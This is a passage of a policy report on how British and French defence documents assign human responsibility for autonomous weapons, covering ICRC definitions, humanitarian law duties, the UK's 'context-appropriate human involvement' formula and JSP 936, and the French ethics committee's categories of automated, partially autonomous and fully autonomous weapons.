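# Human responsibility for autonomous weapons in British, French, German, Dutch and Australian defence policy

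## Background: weapons that select targets and the people who answer for them

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A sea mine is an early, simple example because it explodes when a ship triggers it, without anyone choosing that ship. States agreed limits on such mines as early as 1907. Better sensors and software now allow weapons that move, search a wide area and tell one type of vehicle from another, and the governments that buy them have to settle who is responsible for what they hit. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia all hold that a human being stays responsible, but they say so in different words and in different kinds of document. As of December 2026, no treaty defines what those words must mean.

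### From activation to impact

Suppose an army wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars before its own aircraft arrive. At 05:30 a captain orders the launch of a small armed drone. Her team has loaded a description of the signal from one type of military radar, drawn a search area ten kilometres square and set a two-hour limit. The drone circles until 06:10, when a radar below switches on. The drone's receiver picks up the signal, the software matches it to the stored description, and the drone dives and explodes at 06:11. The captain chose the type of target, the area, the time limit and the moment of launch, but nobody approved that particular strike, and she did not know in advance which radar the drone would hit, or exactly where or when.

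The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, considers this gap in the user's knowledge central to the problem. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls the stored description a "target profile", a generalised pattern of heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emission representing a type of target. Anything that fits the profile can trigger the strike. The matching may use artificial intelligence but does not have to, and mines, some ship defence guns and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) already work this way.

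The ICRC's definition covers only weapons with autonomy in the critical functions of identifying, selecting and attacking a target. It excludes a drone that only navigates by itself and a missile that steers itself onto a tank that a gunner has chosen. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the firing to people, although such software may influence what a commander attacks more than any drone does.

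The difference between a target that people chose and one that the weapon found can be small. At a United Nations session on 4 September 2026, the chair of the expert group that debates these weapons recorded how the group distinguishes them. If the attackers have themselves identified a particular enemy formation, it counts as a specific group of targets that people chose. "Every radar of this type inside the square" is a class of targets, and a weapon that finds members of that class for itself is autonomous. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its designers had in mind.

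### In, on or out of the loop

Weapons are commonly described as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the cycle from finding a target to firing at it. Cottier (2023) explained these terms to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has decided to engage. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a supervisor watches and can halt it. At least 30 countries use defensive systems of this kind, because incoming fire leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. With the human out of the loop, no operator can intervene.

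The captain's drone, as described, has no human in or on its loop. If it had a radio link and an abort button, a human would be "on the loop", though the captain's decision at 05:30 would be the same. Using this shorthand to assign responsibility is a problem because it describes what somebody can do in the last minutes before impact, when much of what determines the outcome has already happened. Cottier distinguishes three stages at which people exercise control. During development, engineers and testers establish how the weapon behaves and set its operating limits. At activation, a commander decides to use it for a particular task, and needs to understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate. During operation, somebody may supervise, and "in", "on" and "out" refer only to this stage.

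Being in the loop also does not guarantee that a person makes a real decision. A soldier with four seconds to press "approve" is in the loop but has little time to think. Cottier cites a 2015 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which held that control is meaningful only when people make informed, conscious decisions, and that pushing a button because a light has come on does not qualify. A supervisor on the loop of a fast defensive gun may likewise have a veto but no time to use it. By contrast, a person who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled has still made a choice. People have fought without a live view of the target area since at least the catapult, as Cottier remarks, and were still considered responsible for what they launched.

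### The duties of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

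A gunner who can see a tank can apply these duties to it, but the captain cannot apply them to a radar she has not yet found. The ICRC concludes that she must judge in advance every strike the drone could make, anywhere in the square and at any time in the two hours, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. She can make that judgement only if area, time and target type are tightly limited. The ICRC also takes the view that the attack begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the assessment, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. The disagreement matters for responsibility because, if the attack began only when the radar switched on at 06:10, nobody would be assessing it at that moment.

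The difficulty depends heavily on the type of target. A military radar is a military objective by its nature and will still be one an hour after launch. A lorry that carries troops in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon, with no change in its outline. People are harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to aim it can look alike to a sensor. For these reasons the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the experts' draft contained neither rule. Governments differ on how much of this existing law already requires, and some would not accept all of the ICRC's strict reading.

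Even a genuine radar can be an unlawful target at times. If its crew has parked it beside an occupied block of flats, an attack would satisfy the rule of distinction but might be disproportionate. The duty to call off such an attack assumes that someone can find out and intervene. The ICRC holds that using a weapon too fast for human intervention does not excuse the attacker, and that the law may require the attacker to use another available weapon if it would let a person stop the strike and spare civilians.

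The state has a separate legal duty before any commander receives an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which all five countries are parties, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and ask whether a treaty bans it outright, whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective, and whether they can limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, this means reviewers must be able to understand and predict how it selects targets. A later change in how it selects them calls for a new review, and the ICRC applies this to software that continues to learn after approval.

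An Article 36 review can result in conditional approval. The reviewers might approve the radar drone for use in open country but not in towns. They do not judge particular attacks, so a commander can still use an approved weapon unlawfully.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Suppose the drone struck a civilian weather radar whose signal resembled the profile, and killed two technicians. Three sets of rules would each assign responsibility differently.

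Under state responsibility, if the strike broke international law, the state whose forces launched the drone is answerable to other states and owes reparation, even if no individual is proved guilty. Cottier reports the view that a state is also responsible if it uses an autonomous weapon that it has not adequately designed, tested or reviewed. This matters because international law hardly applies to the manufacturer. A company may face a civil claim in a national court for a defective product, but humanitarian law places no formal duty on it, so the state that bought the weapon has to check it.

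Individual criminal liability depends on what a person knew and intended. A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to violate the law and a commander who activates a weapon that cannot operate lawfully where she sends it are both clear cases of liability. Cottier adds the commander who knowingly launches a system whose effects she cannot reasonably foresee, if a court finds the decision reckless. The captain in the example probably did none of these things. She had test results, a cleared weapon and a profile that specialists had written. If the matching software simply failed, proving a crime against her could be difficult or impossible. Critics have this case in mind when they speak of an accountability gap.

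Criminal law can also hold a commander liable for the crimes of subordinates. Cottier describes this liability as requiring that the commander knew of the wrongful acts and failed to prevent or punish them, but the treaties do not require actual knowledge. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, it is enough that a superior had information that should have led him to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court extends to military commanders who should have known. The doctrine is less helpful for autonomous weapons because it presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. A colonel may be liable for what a captain did with a drone, but if the drone itself errs, there is no guilty subordinate, and a prosecutor would have to find fault in some human decision to build, approve or launch it.

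Administrative accountability operates inside the ministry and the armed forces. It covers who signed the test report, who released the software, who approved the search area, and who must explain these choices to a superior. The consequences can be a reprimand, a lost post or the withdrawal of the weapon, even if no crime was committed. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states maintain internal procedures to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. It would also have them provide controls that operators can understand, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Without these, an inquiry may find that none of the people who signed off on the weapon understood it.

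One strike can produce any combination of the three kinds of responsibility. The state might pay compensation for the technicians' deaths while prosecutors find no crime and the ministry dismisses the official who approved a poor test. A government that promises "human responsibility" may therefore be committing itself to a lot or a little, depending on which kind it means.

### Whom a document binds

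The five governments have set out their positions in texts that differ in binding force. A policy statement declares what a government intends. Ministers may suffer politically for departing from it, but they can revise it, and a soldier who acts against it commits no offence unless orders or law contain the same rule. An internal directive may attract little public notice, but it binds officials and soldiers, whose superiors can discipline them for ignoring it. The ministry that issued the directive can usually amend it.

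An advisory committee's opinion is not binding. It becomes policy only to the extent that the minister adopts it, so it is risky to quote a committee's definition as the government's own. A letter to parliament comes from the minister, and members can hold the minister to it through questions, motions and ultimately a vote of no confidence, but it does not give instructions to a battery commander.

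International texts need the same care. The chair of the UN expert group told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The conference brings together the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record at the United Nations that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, and that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. Austria, which wants a binding protocol, complained afterwards about late deletions. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the review conference in November opened a path towards an agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept a binding one. For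 now, then, most of the detail about who must do what is in countries' own documents.

### Five questions for each policy

The same five questions can be put to each of the five governments.

1. Which weapons does the government rule out? Several governments reject "fully autonomous" weapons, and the promise is only as wide as the definition behind it. A definition narrow enough to describe no existing machine costs nothing to honour.
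2. Where must a human exercise judgement: in design and testing, at activation, before each shot, or at all of these points?
3. Who is responsible, and in which of the three senses? A named official, the chain of command and "the state" are different answers.
4. Which AI systems does the policy cover? Some rules apply only to weapons. Others extend to decision-support software, which never fires but may have chosen the target.
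5. Whom does the document bind, and who can change it?

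## United Kingdom: context-appropriate human involvement

Before 2022, Britain's promise not to build autonomous weapons relied on an unusually narrow definition of autonomy. The Ministry of Defence's 2017 joint doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight.

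Armies use "intent" for the purpose behind an order. Suppose a brigade commander tells a company to hold a bridge and explains that the aim is to keep the enemy from crossing the river before dark. If enemy engineers start laying a pontoon two kilometres upstream, a competent company commander sees that holding the bridge no longer serves that aim, and moves. A machine would have to make a similar judgement to count as autonomous under the 2017 doctrine. The captain's radar-hunting drone only compares one radio signal with another, so it would dive on a matching radar even an hour after a ceasefire.

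In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, Christian Enemark contrasted the British definition of autonomous weapons with the ICRC's broader one, which covers some weapons that already exist. The British definition seemed to him to cover only systems controlled by highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. He presumed that the Ministry of Defence had those future systems in mind when it gave assurances that it operated no lethal autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any.

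JSP 936, a ministry directive of November 2024, keeps much of the 2017 wording but no longer requires an autonomous system to be capable of understanding. AGORA, an online archive of AI rules, holds a copy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), in which such a system need only be capable of "acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". The change matters little because the directive applies to military AI at every level of autonomy.

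### The sentence of June 2022

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence shifted its focus from how much a machine understands to what people do with it. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but it insists on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets".

The list of functions matches the critical functions and joins them with "and", so this sentence does not cover software that identifies targets and leaves the attack to a soldier, though the rest of the policy does. "Involvement" is broader than "control" or "decision", because an engineer who sets a recognition threshold two years before a strike is involved in it. "Context-appropriate" does not specify the amount or type of involvement, which the ministry says it will consider case by case.

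In the next sentence, which matters more in practice, the ministry writes that involvement "could mean" some form of real-time supervision, or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The captain exercised the second kind at 05:30, when she launched the drone with a target type, a search area and a time limit. On a plain reading, the policy permits a weapon that nobody watches after launch. The ministry gives no maximum area or duration, and "could" leaves room for other forms of involvement.

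The ministry defends this latitude with the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons. The ship's defences may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react, so always requiring live supervision would put the crew at risk. This is a good argument for a defensive gun at sea, but a much weaker one for a munition that circles over a town for an hour, where civilians are present and someone would have time to look. The 2022 policy has no rule that distinguishes the two cases.

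The ministry holds that limits set at the outset would be arbitrary and would soon be out of date. It compares AI to electricity. Planners of a new system decide what they want it to achieve, and engineers deal with electrical safety along the way. The ministry accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly. It also says that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", and makes teams of humans and machines its default.

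In a one-page annex on lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry says that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement are unacceptable. It then states that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapon systems and "no intention of developing them". It does not define "fully autonomous" there, so readers have to infer the meaning from the preceding description of unacceptable weapons.

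The annex also sets a slightly higher standard. In it, the government opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", arguing that their use could not satisfy international humanitarian law. The words "meaningful" and "throughout" do not appear in the main sentence. "Throughout" must mean that people exercise judgement at several stages, from design to use, rather than continuously, since the ministry has already said that live supervision is sometimes unnecessary.

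### Responsibility among the five principles

The same policy sets five ethical principles for all military AI, from payroll software to missiles. "Human-centricity" requires officials to assess a system's effects on everyone, including the targets of an attack. "Understanding" requires people who work with a system to know enough about it for their role. "Bias and harm mitigation" requires those responsible to look for unintended harm and reduce it, and "reliability" requires systems to be demonstrably robust and secure.

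"Responsibility", the second of the five principles, bears most directly on who answers for a strike. The ministry argues that humans are "unique moral agents" and must therefore always be responsible for how Defence uses AI. It recognises that AI can make this responsibility less clear, because software may sort and filter what a commander sees, take over steps that people used to perform, or keep learning after it enters service.

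Somebody must state how humans control the system and where that control ends. Responsibility for each element and ownership of each risk must be clear from development to decommissioning, even when several suppliers have built the parts. Moving a system to a new setting counts as a new deployment. If the Army moved the radar drone from open country to a port city, it would have to redefine who owns each risk.

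In British military safety practice, a "duty holder" manages activities that could endanger life. The ministry also says that duty holders should not accept responsibility for an AI system unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This gives them grounds to refuse a system, and it is the closest the document comes to a way of stopping one from being adopted. However, it depends on an officer being willing to turn down equipment that the rest of the organisation wants.

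### The Lords ask for a definition

On 5 September 2022 an MP asked how the ministry would spell out "context-appropriate human involvement" so that officers had guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable. The question appears in *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary business. In another answer on the site, the government promised meaningful and context-appropriate involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". It evidently expected to deploy such weapons, and its denial covered only "fully" autonomous ones. In 2023 an MP asked James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. Forces News reported that he answered with the 2022 sentence, which does not promise direct control.

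A House of Lords committee spent much of 2023 examining autonomous weapons. One witness, according to the UK Parliament transcript, called Britain "a bit of an international outlier" on defining them, but thought that context-appropriate human involvement might gain support abroad if somebody worked through what it meant. The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023, argued that Britain could not make meaningful policy on autonomous weapons without an operational definition, and that other states had written flexible ones.

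The committee proposed its own definitions. A fully autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can find, choose and lethally attack targets with no further action by its operator. A partially autonomous one has varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification and engagement. The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a system's life, particularly in the selection and attack of targets, and training that would give operators the confidence to override a machine. It asked the government to show that its Article 36 reviews could adequately assess weapons that continue to learn, and to help agree an international instrument prohibiting systems that cannot comply with the law.

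In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Government declined to adopt any official definition of autonomous weapons. Its main reason was that participants in the international debate tend to treat a state's definition as the starting point for a ban, which it saw as a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It added that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold others back while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves. It also maintained that existing law already prohibits the outcomes that worried the House of Lords committee.

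The stronger objection was technical. The committee's definition depends on what a system *can* do after activation and ignores the controls around it. A naval gun with an automatic mode would count as fully autonomous even if its crew never used that mode, as would many defensive systems that nobody proposes to scrap.

Even so, adopting a definition would not by itself have prohibited any weapon. The government could have accepted the committee's wording and then said which fully autonomous weapons it would accept and under what limits, or it could have set the boundary elsewhere, as France has done. Instead, it refused to define fully autonomous weapons while still promising never to have them.

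The response explained both "context-appropriate" and "human involvement". Context includes the system's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risk that it will behave unexpectedly. High-speed air defence or an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than an operation in a crowded city. Human involvement covers every point at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" the system. This means testing, training and policy before use; setting parameters and monitoring during use; and reports and investigations afterwards. Counting investigations as involvement stretches the word, since they may improve later strikes but cannot control the one being investigated.

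The government conceded more on other points. It agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that operators need proper training, though less technical knowledge than a software engineer. It said a new legal review would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon, but set no threshold for a material change. It declined to back a new treaty and held that existing humanitarian law was enough.

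### Is the definition circular?

In its February 2024 response, the government also combined two terms and now spoke of "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners and the Dutch government had long used the term "meaningful human control". In British usage, it became the result that human involvement has to produce.

Later in 2024, in *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the UK Government came closer to defining fully autonomous weapon systems than it had been willing to for the Lords. It described them as systems that lack "context appropriate human involvement" or fall outside human responsibility and accountability, and said that no state should develop or deploy them.

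The second half of that definition describes almost nothing, because the government insists elsewhere in the submission that nobody can remove human responsibility, whatever the level of autonomy. If so, no weapon can operate outside it. A charitable reader might take the words to mean a weapon for which nobody has been made answerable, which could happen in a badly run programme. But that would be an organisational failure, and it could happen with any weapon, including an ordinary rifle.

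The first half raises a different problem because the ministry decides, case by case, what human involvement a weapon's context calls for. A weapon is fully autonomous if it lacks that involvement. When the ministry approves a weapon, it judges the human involvement in it appropriate, so it can never find that it has approved a fully autonomous weapon unless it concludes that its earlier judgement was wrong.

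The British definition excludes certain ways of using a weapon rather than the weapon itself. For example, the Army might launch one drone to attack military radars inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours, and an identical drone to attack any vehicle it meets, with no boundary, until its battery dies. Both are fully autonomous under the Lords' definition, but under the British one the first is probably acceptable and the second surely is not. This fits badly with the assurance that Britain does not *possess* such weapons, because the same drone could be acceptable or excluded depending on its orders that day.

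According to the submission, human involvement must produce enough control to satisfy Britain's policies, its ethical principles and its obligations under international humanitarian law. People outside the ministry can judge the legal part for themselves, which keeps the definition from being wholly circular. A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) similarly tied the need for human intervention to what people must do to meet their legal obligations in their particular roles.

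This reading gives "appropriate" a fixed minimum but makes the promise less impressive, because it was already unlawful to use a weapon whose users cannot comply with humanitarian law. Any British requirement beyond the law would have to come from the ministry's own principles and the procedures that put them into effect.

### How JSP 936 assigns responsibility

Those procedures are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. This Joint Service Publication, an internal rulebook for the ministry and all the armed forces, turns the five principles into instructions, using "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It covers weapons and decision-support systems, including object recognition in surveillance and software that proposes courses of action. It does not cover office tools whose output carries little risk.

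The rules for a particular system begin with a description of how people control it. For every agreed context of use, a statement must set out where context-appropriate human involvement takes place and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the context changes, both must be examined again. For the radar drone, the statement would presumably locate human involvement in the target profile, the choice of area and duration, and the order to launch. It would also have to name the people who answer for the drone's use. This is the most concrete form of the British formula, because officials must commit themselves before a strike.

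The ministry states that neither the operator nor the duty holder is solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour. Senior managers must identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. Large or ethically risky projects should have an ethics manager and some independent check on ethics, but the ethics manager may also be a safety or quality manager.

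Each major organisation in Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that all its AI projects have proper assurance. When a system moves from developers to a fighting unit, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year, the organisation's executive board sends a statement of ethical assurance to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Paul Lincoln, who held that post during the Lords inquiry, said in a UK Parliament transcript that he had overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the defence AI strategy.

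Approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

| Ethical risk remaining after controls | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |

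The rating uses the risk that remains when controls work as intended. For example, a team might judge that the radar drone carries a severe risk of killing civilians if it can be used anywhere, but only a moderate risk if it is limited to open country and two hours' flight. Approval can then stay within the Army. This makes sense if the limits hold, but a team that is optimistic about the controls will have them checked by someone of lower rank.

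The directive singles out AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention. It requires referral to the ministry's AI policy unit where the risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. The wording leaves unclear whether every AI weapon must go to that unit or only the riskier ones. Under either reading, a weapon does not automatically go to a minister. The framework for scoring risks is in a second part of the directive, and outsiders have had to ask a contact in the ministry for access to it.

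Users must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until somebody at the right level has reviewed it. Some other requirements are flexible, and a project that cannot meet one may adapt it, provided the project assesses and manages the added risk. The covering note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

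The ministry reported on the first year in *Laying the Groundwork*, published in October 2025. Seventeen organisations, including the three services and the nuclear weapons establishment, had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and more than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described implementation as at "a formative stage".

According to the same report, these officers do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for using them in operations. The 2024 submission to the UN places responsibility for use with the trained operators and with commanders at every level, through the ordinary chain of command. It expressly rejects the idea that considering a weapon's whole life cycle shifts command accountability to developers.

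Together, the two documents suggest that responsibility is divided. If the radar drone kills two technicians at a civilian weather station, the captain and her superiors answer for the decision to launch it there, and the specialists who wrote the target profile answer to the ministry for the profile. No single official is responsible for the whole chain of decisions, so an inquiry would have to reconstruct it. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch might also investigate the causes, but the 2022 policy describes the Branch's investigations as "no-blame", so any discipline would need a separate process.

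### Campaigners' objections and the ministry's answers

The British advocacy organisation Article 36 published an early reaction to the policy from members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign. The paper, *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, welcomed the recognition that some machine decisions in combat would be unacceptable, but complained that the policy lacked detail and showed no sign of real leadership.

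The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel might have been best placed to supply the detail, but it did not do so. Its members were outside experts and officials, and included Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director. The panel helped to write the five principles but, according to an annex to the 2022 policy, had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. When the Lords later asked the government to widen the panel's remit to ethics in autonomous weapons, the government answered that the existing terms of reference already covered the subject.

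Drone Wars UK, which researches and campaigns on military drones, is harsher. Its *Killing By Code* calls the 2022 formula "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and says nobody can know how it will work in practice. The group made this criticism in connection with contracts for 26 companies to develop software that supports the British Army's targeting decisions. Computer Weekly quoted the group's director as saying that faster targeting erodes human oversight and accountability and will inevitably kill more civilians.

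The ministry answers the charge of vagueness most directly in the covering note to JSP 936. It argues that whether a system complies depends on how it does something rather than what it does. Because the same concept can succeed or fail ethically depending on choices made at any point in its life, the ministry says it cannot produce a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems.

The argument works against a list of named weapons, but not against every general limit. The ministry could cap the time a weapon may search without fresh orders, or adopt the ICRC's rule against autonomous weapons aimed at people. Neither limit appears in the 2022 policy or the 2024 UN submission. "Meaningless" is still too strong, because JSP 936 requires officials to write down where the human involvement lies. But outsiders rarely see those statements, so Drone Wars UK has a point that the public cannot tell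 how the policy works.

Context-appropriate human involvement is harder to apply to targeting software than to drones. In *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, Drone Wars UK argues that a system like Asgard, an Army project that uses AI to find targets, may locate tanks on an open plain during an exercise, but that most wars take place in cluttered, complicated places. A more ambitious project, the Digital Targeting Web, is a planned network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, gives a hypothetical case in which a ship detects drones approaching a British base and passes the data to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

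The people making these decisions are plainly involved, but how much they decide depends on how much time they have and whether they can check the software's output. The project's own priorities matter here. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill of the defence think tank RUSI, examines the friction that arises when automation shortens the time for decisions. UK Defence Journal reported that the paper singles out one of the project's strategic principles, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo". Good preparation can save time, for example when lawyers have cleared a category of target in advance, but a check that is never allowed to cause delay is unlikely to stop a bad strike.

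### Ministerial statements in 2025 and 2026

Ministers now apply the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" more widely than the 2022 sentence did, which covered only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. On 4 February 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, was asked about AI in targeting. He answered that *any* system supporting targeting, which includes software that does not fire weapons, requires context-appropriate human involvement, and that people cannot delegate responsibility for the use of force to machines (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

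In April an MP asked whether the armed services could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. Pollard replied that the ministry does not compel companies outside their contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026). He added that the ministry "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. This wording is firmer than having "no intention" of developing them, and "capabilities" is broader than "weapons", but the test of what is appropriate did not change.

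That summer, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The new ministers have been quick to expand military AI. On 24 August Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) puts planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030.

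They have not offered new wording to go with the money. When an MP asked in October how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office referred to "safe, legal and ethical" development and practical measures to reduce risk (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). It did not mention human involvement, though the question was about diplomacy rather than weapons in particular. The review of JSP 936 is a better opportunity for revision. The ministry undertook to review the document at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026.

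Cole and Wilkinson want the new government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it applies its policies. JSP 936 already requires teams to set performance targets and show that their systems meet them. It also allows teams to adapt requirements they cannot meet, and Parliament has no routine way of finding out when a weapons team has done so.

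## France: the Defence Ethics Committee's line between fully and partially autonomous weapons

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, dated 29 April 2021, separates the autonomous weapons that French forces might use under certain conditions from those they should never have. The British government later refused to give the House of Lords this kind of definition.

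Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, set up the committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it the same day for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. She chose its 18 members, who included a former chief of the defence staff, a neurologist, a historian, an engineer from the national aerospace research centre and the president of a mutual bank. At least ten held or had held posts in the armed forces or the ministry. The committee advises political and military leaders on the ethics of new technology but cannot bind them. The ministry at first condemned fully autonomous weapons and promised to study the opinion, according to the AI news site ActuIA.

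The committee wrote six principles (P1 to P6) and 25 guidelines (G1 to G25) for officials to apply to any weapon, rather than judging weapons one by one. It excluded remotely piloted drones and decision-support software, though it accepted that such software raises ethical problems of its own. It included cyber weapons that can kill, for example through an attack on a hospital. Its later opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, covers military AI more broadly, with nine principles and twelve recommendations.

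### Automated weapons, PALWS and LAWS

The committee's members disliked the word "autonomous" because in philosophy an autonomous being sets its own rules, and in their view no machine does that. The committee argues that a machine's autonomy comes from software, and that people wrote the software's rules, including any rule that allows the machine to disregard the others. It therefore borrowed a more limited idea from robotics. A machine has "decision-making autonomy" if it can compute and carry out non-trivial actions by itself in a changing environment, within specifications that people have set.

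Automated weapons rank lowest on the committee's scale because they lack this ability. For example, the proximity fuze on an air-to-air missile has one main sensor that detects an object and one main reaction that destroys it. The committee also treats functions such as holding altitude or staying in contact as mere automation that raises no particular ethical difficulty.

Partially autonomous lethal weapon systems, or PALWS, come above them. Under the definition, a commander who has assessed the situation may assign the machine critical functions, including identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target, within limits of time and space and under set conditions. The commander remains responsible. The machine must have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report.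 Assessing the situation means reasoning through everything that bears on the military position and then deciding what to do, so switching on a weapon only because it is scheduled does not count.

The committee rejects lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), whose definition also has two parts. The weapon's programming lets it change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. It can also compute a decision and act on it without human command assessing the situation. The definition joins these parts with "and", so a weapon has to meet both.

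The French original, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), uses SALA for LAWS and SALIA for PALWS. SALIA stands for lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy". The word "partially" appears only in the English name, which the committee itself proposed. It makes the middle category sound more limited than the French name does.

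The committee's definition of LAWS is narrow. In July 2020 two members of parliament, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, had defined them more broadly, as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Many PALWS would meet that description. The committee stayed closer to the position French diplomats had taken at the UN in 2019, and to the definitions of the armed forces' joint doctrine centre, which reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that do not yet exist. As a result, according to an appendix to the committee's opinion, a weapon that is "autonomous" for the International Committee of the Red Cross may be only "semi-autonomous" for the French doctrine centre.

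The two definitions also leave a gap. For example, an officer might launch a drone with fixed software to strike any vehicle it finds, with no limits of time or space. The drone would not count as a LAWS because it cannot rewrite its rules, nor as a PALWS because that definition requires such limits. The committee's guidelines would forbid the launch, but its refusal to make or export LAWS would not cover the drone.

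### Why a naval mine counts as automated

Unlike the Red Cross, the committee does not count naval mines as autonomous. It groups them with proximity fuzes because each has one main sensor and one main reaction.

Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, explained the reasoning in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. Once deployed, both automated and autonomous weapons can work without people. An automated weapon always reacts the same way to the same stimulus, whereas an autonomous one can learn and adjust as its surroundings change. He argued that mines and some air-defence systems do not need to adapt because they do not face unexpected situations.

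This is a reasonable way to sort machines, but it measures the complexity of a weapon's computation and reveals little about how far people are from the killing. A mine laid in March may sink a ship in June, long after the situation an officer assessed has changed. It may also be worse than a sophisticated drone at telling a warship from a ferry. Other law restricts mines, but the committee's worry about weapons acting without a human assessment applies to them at least as strongly.

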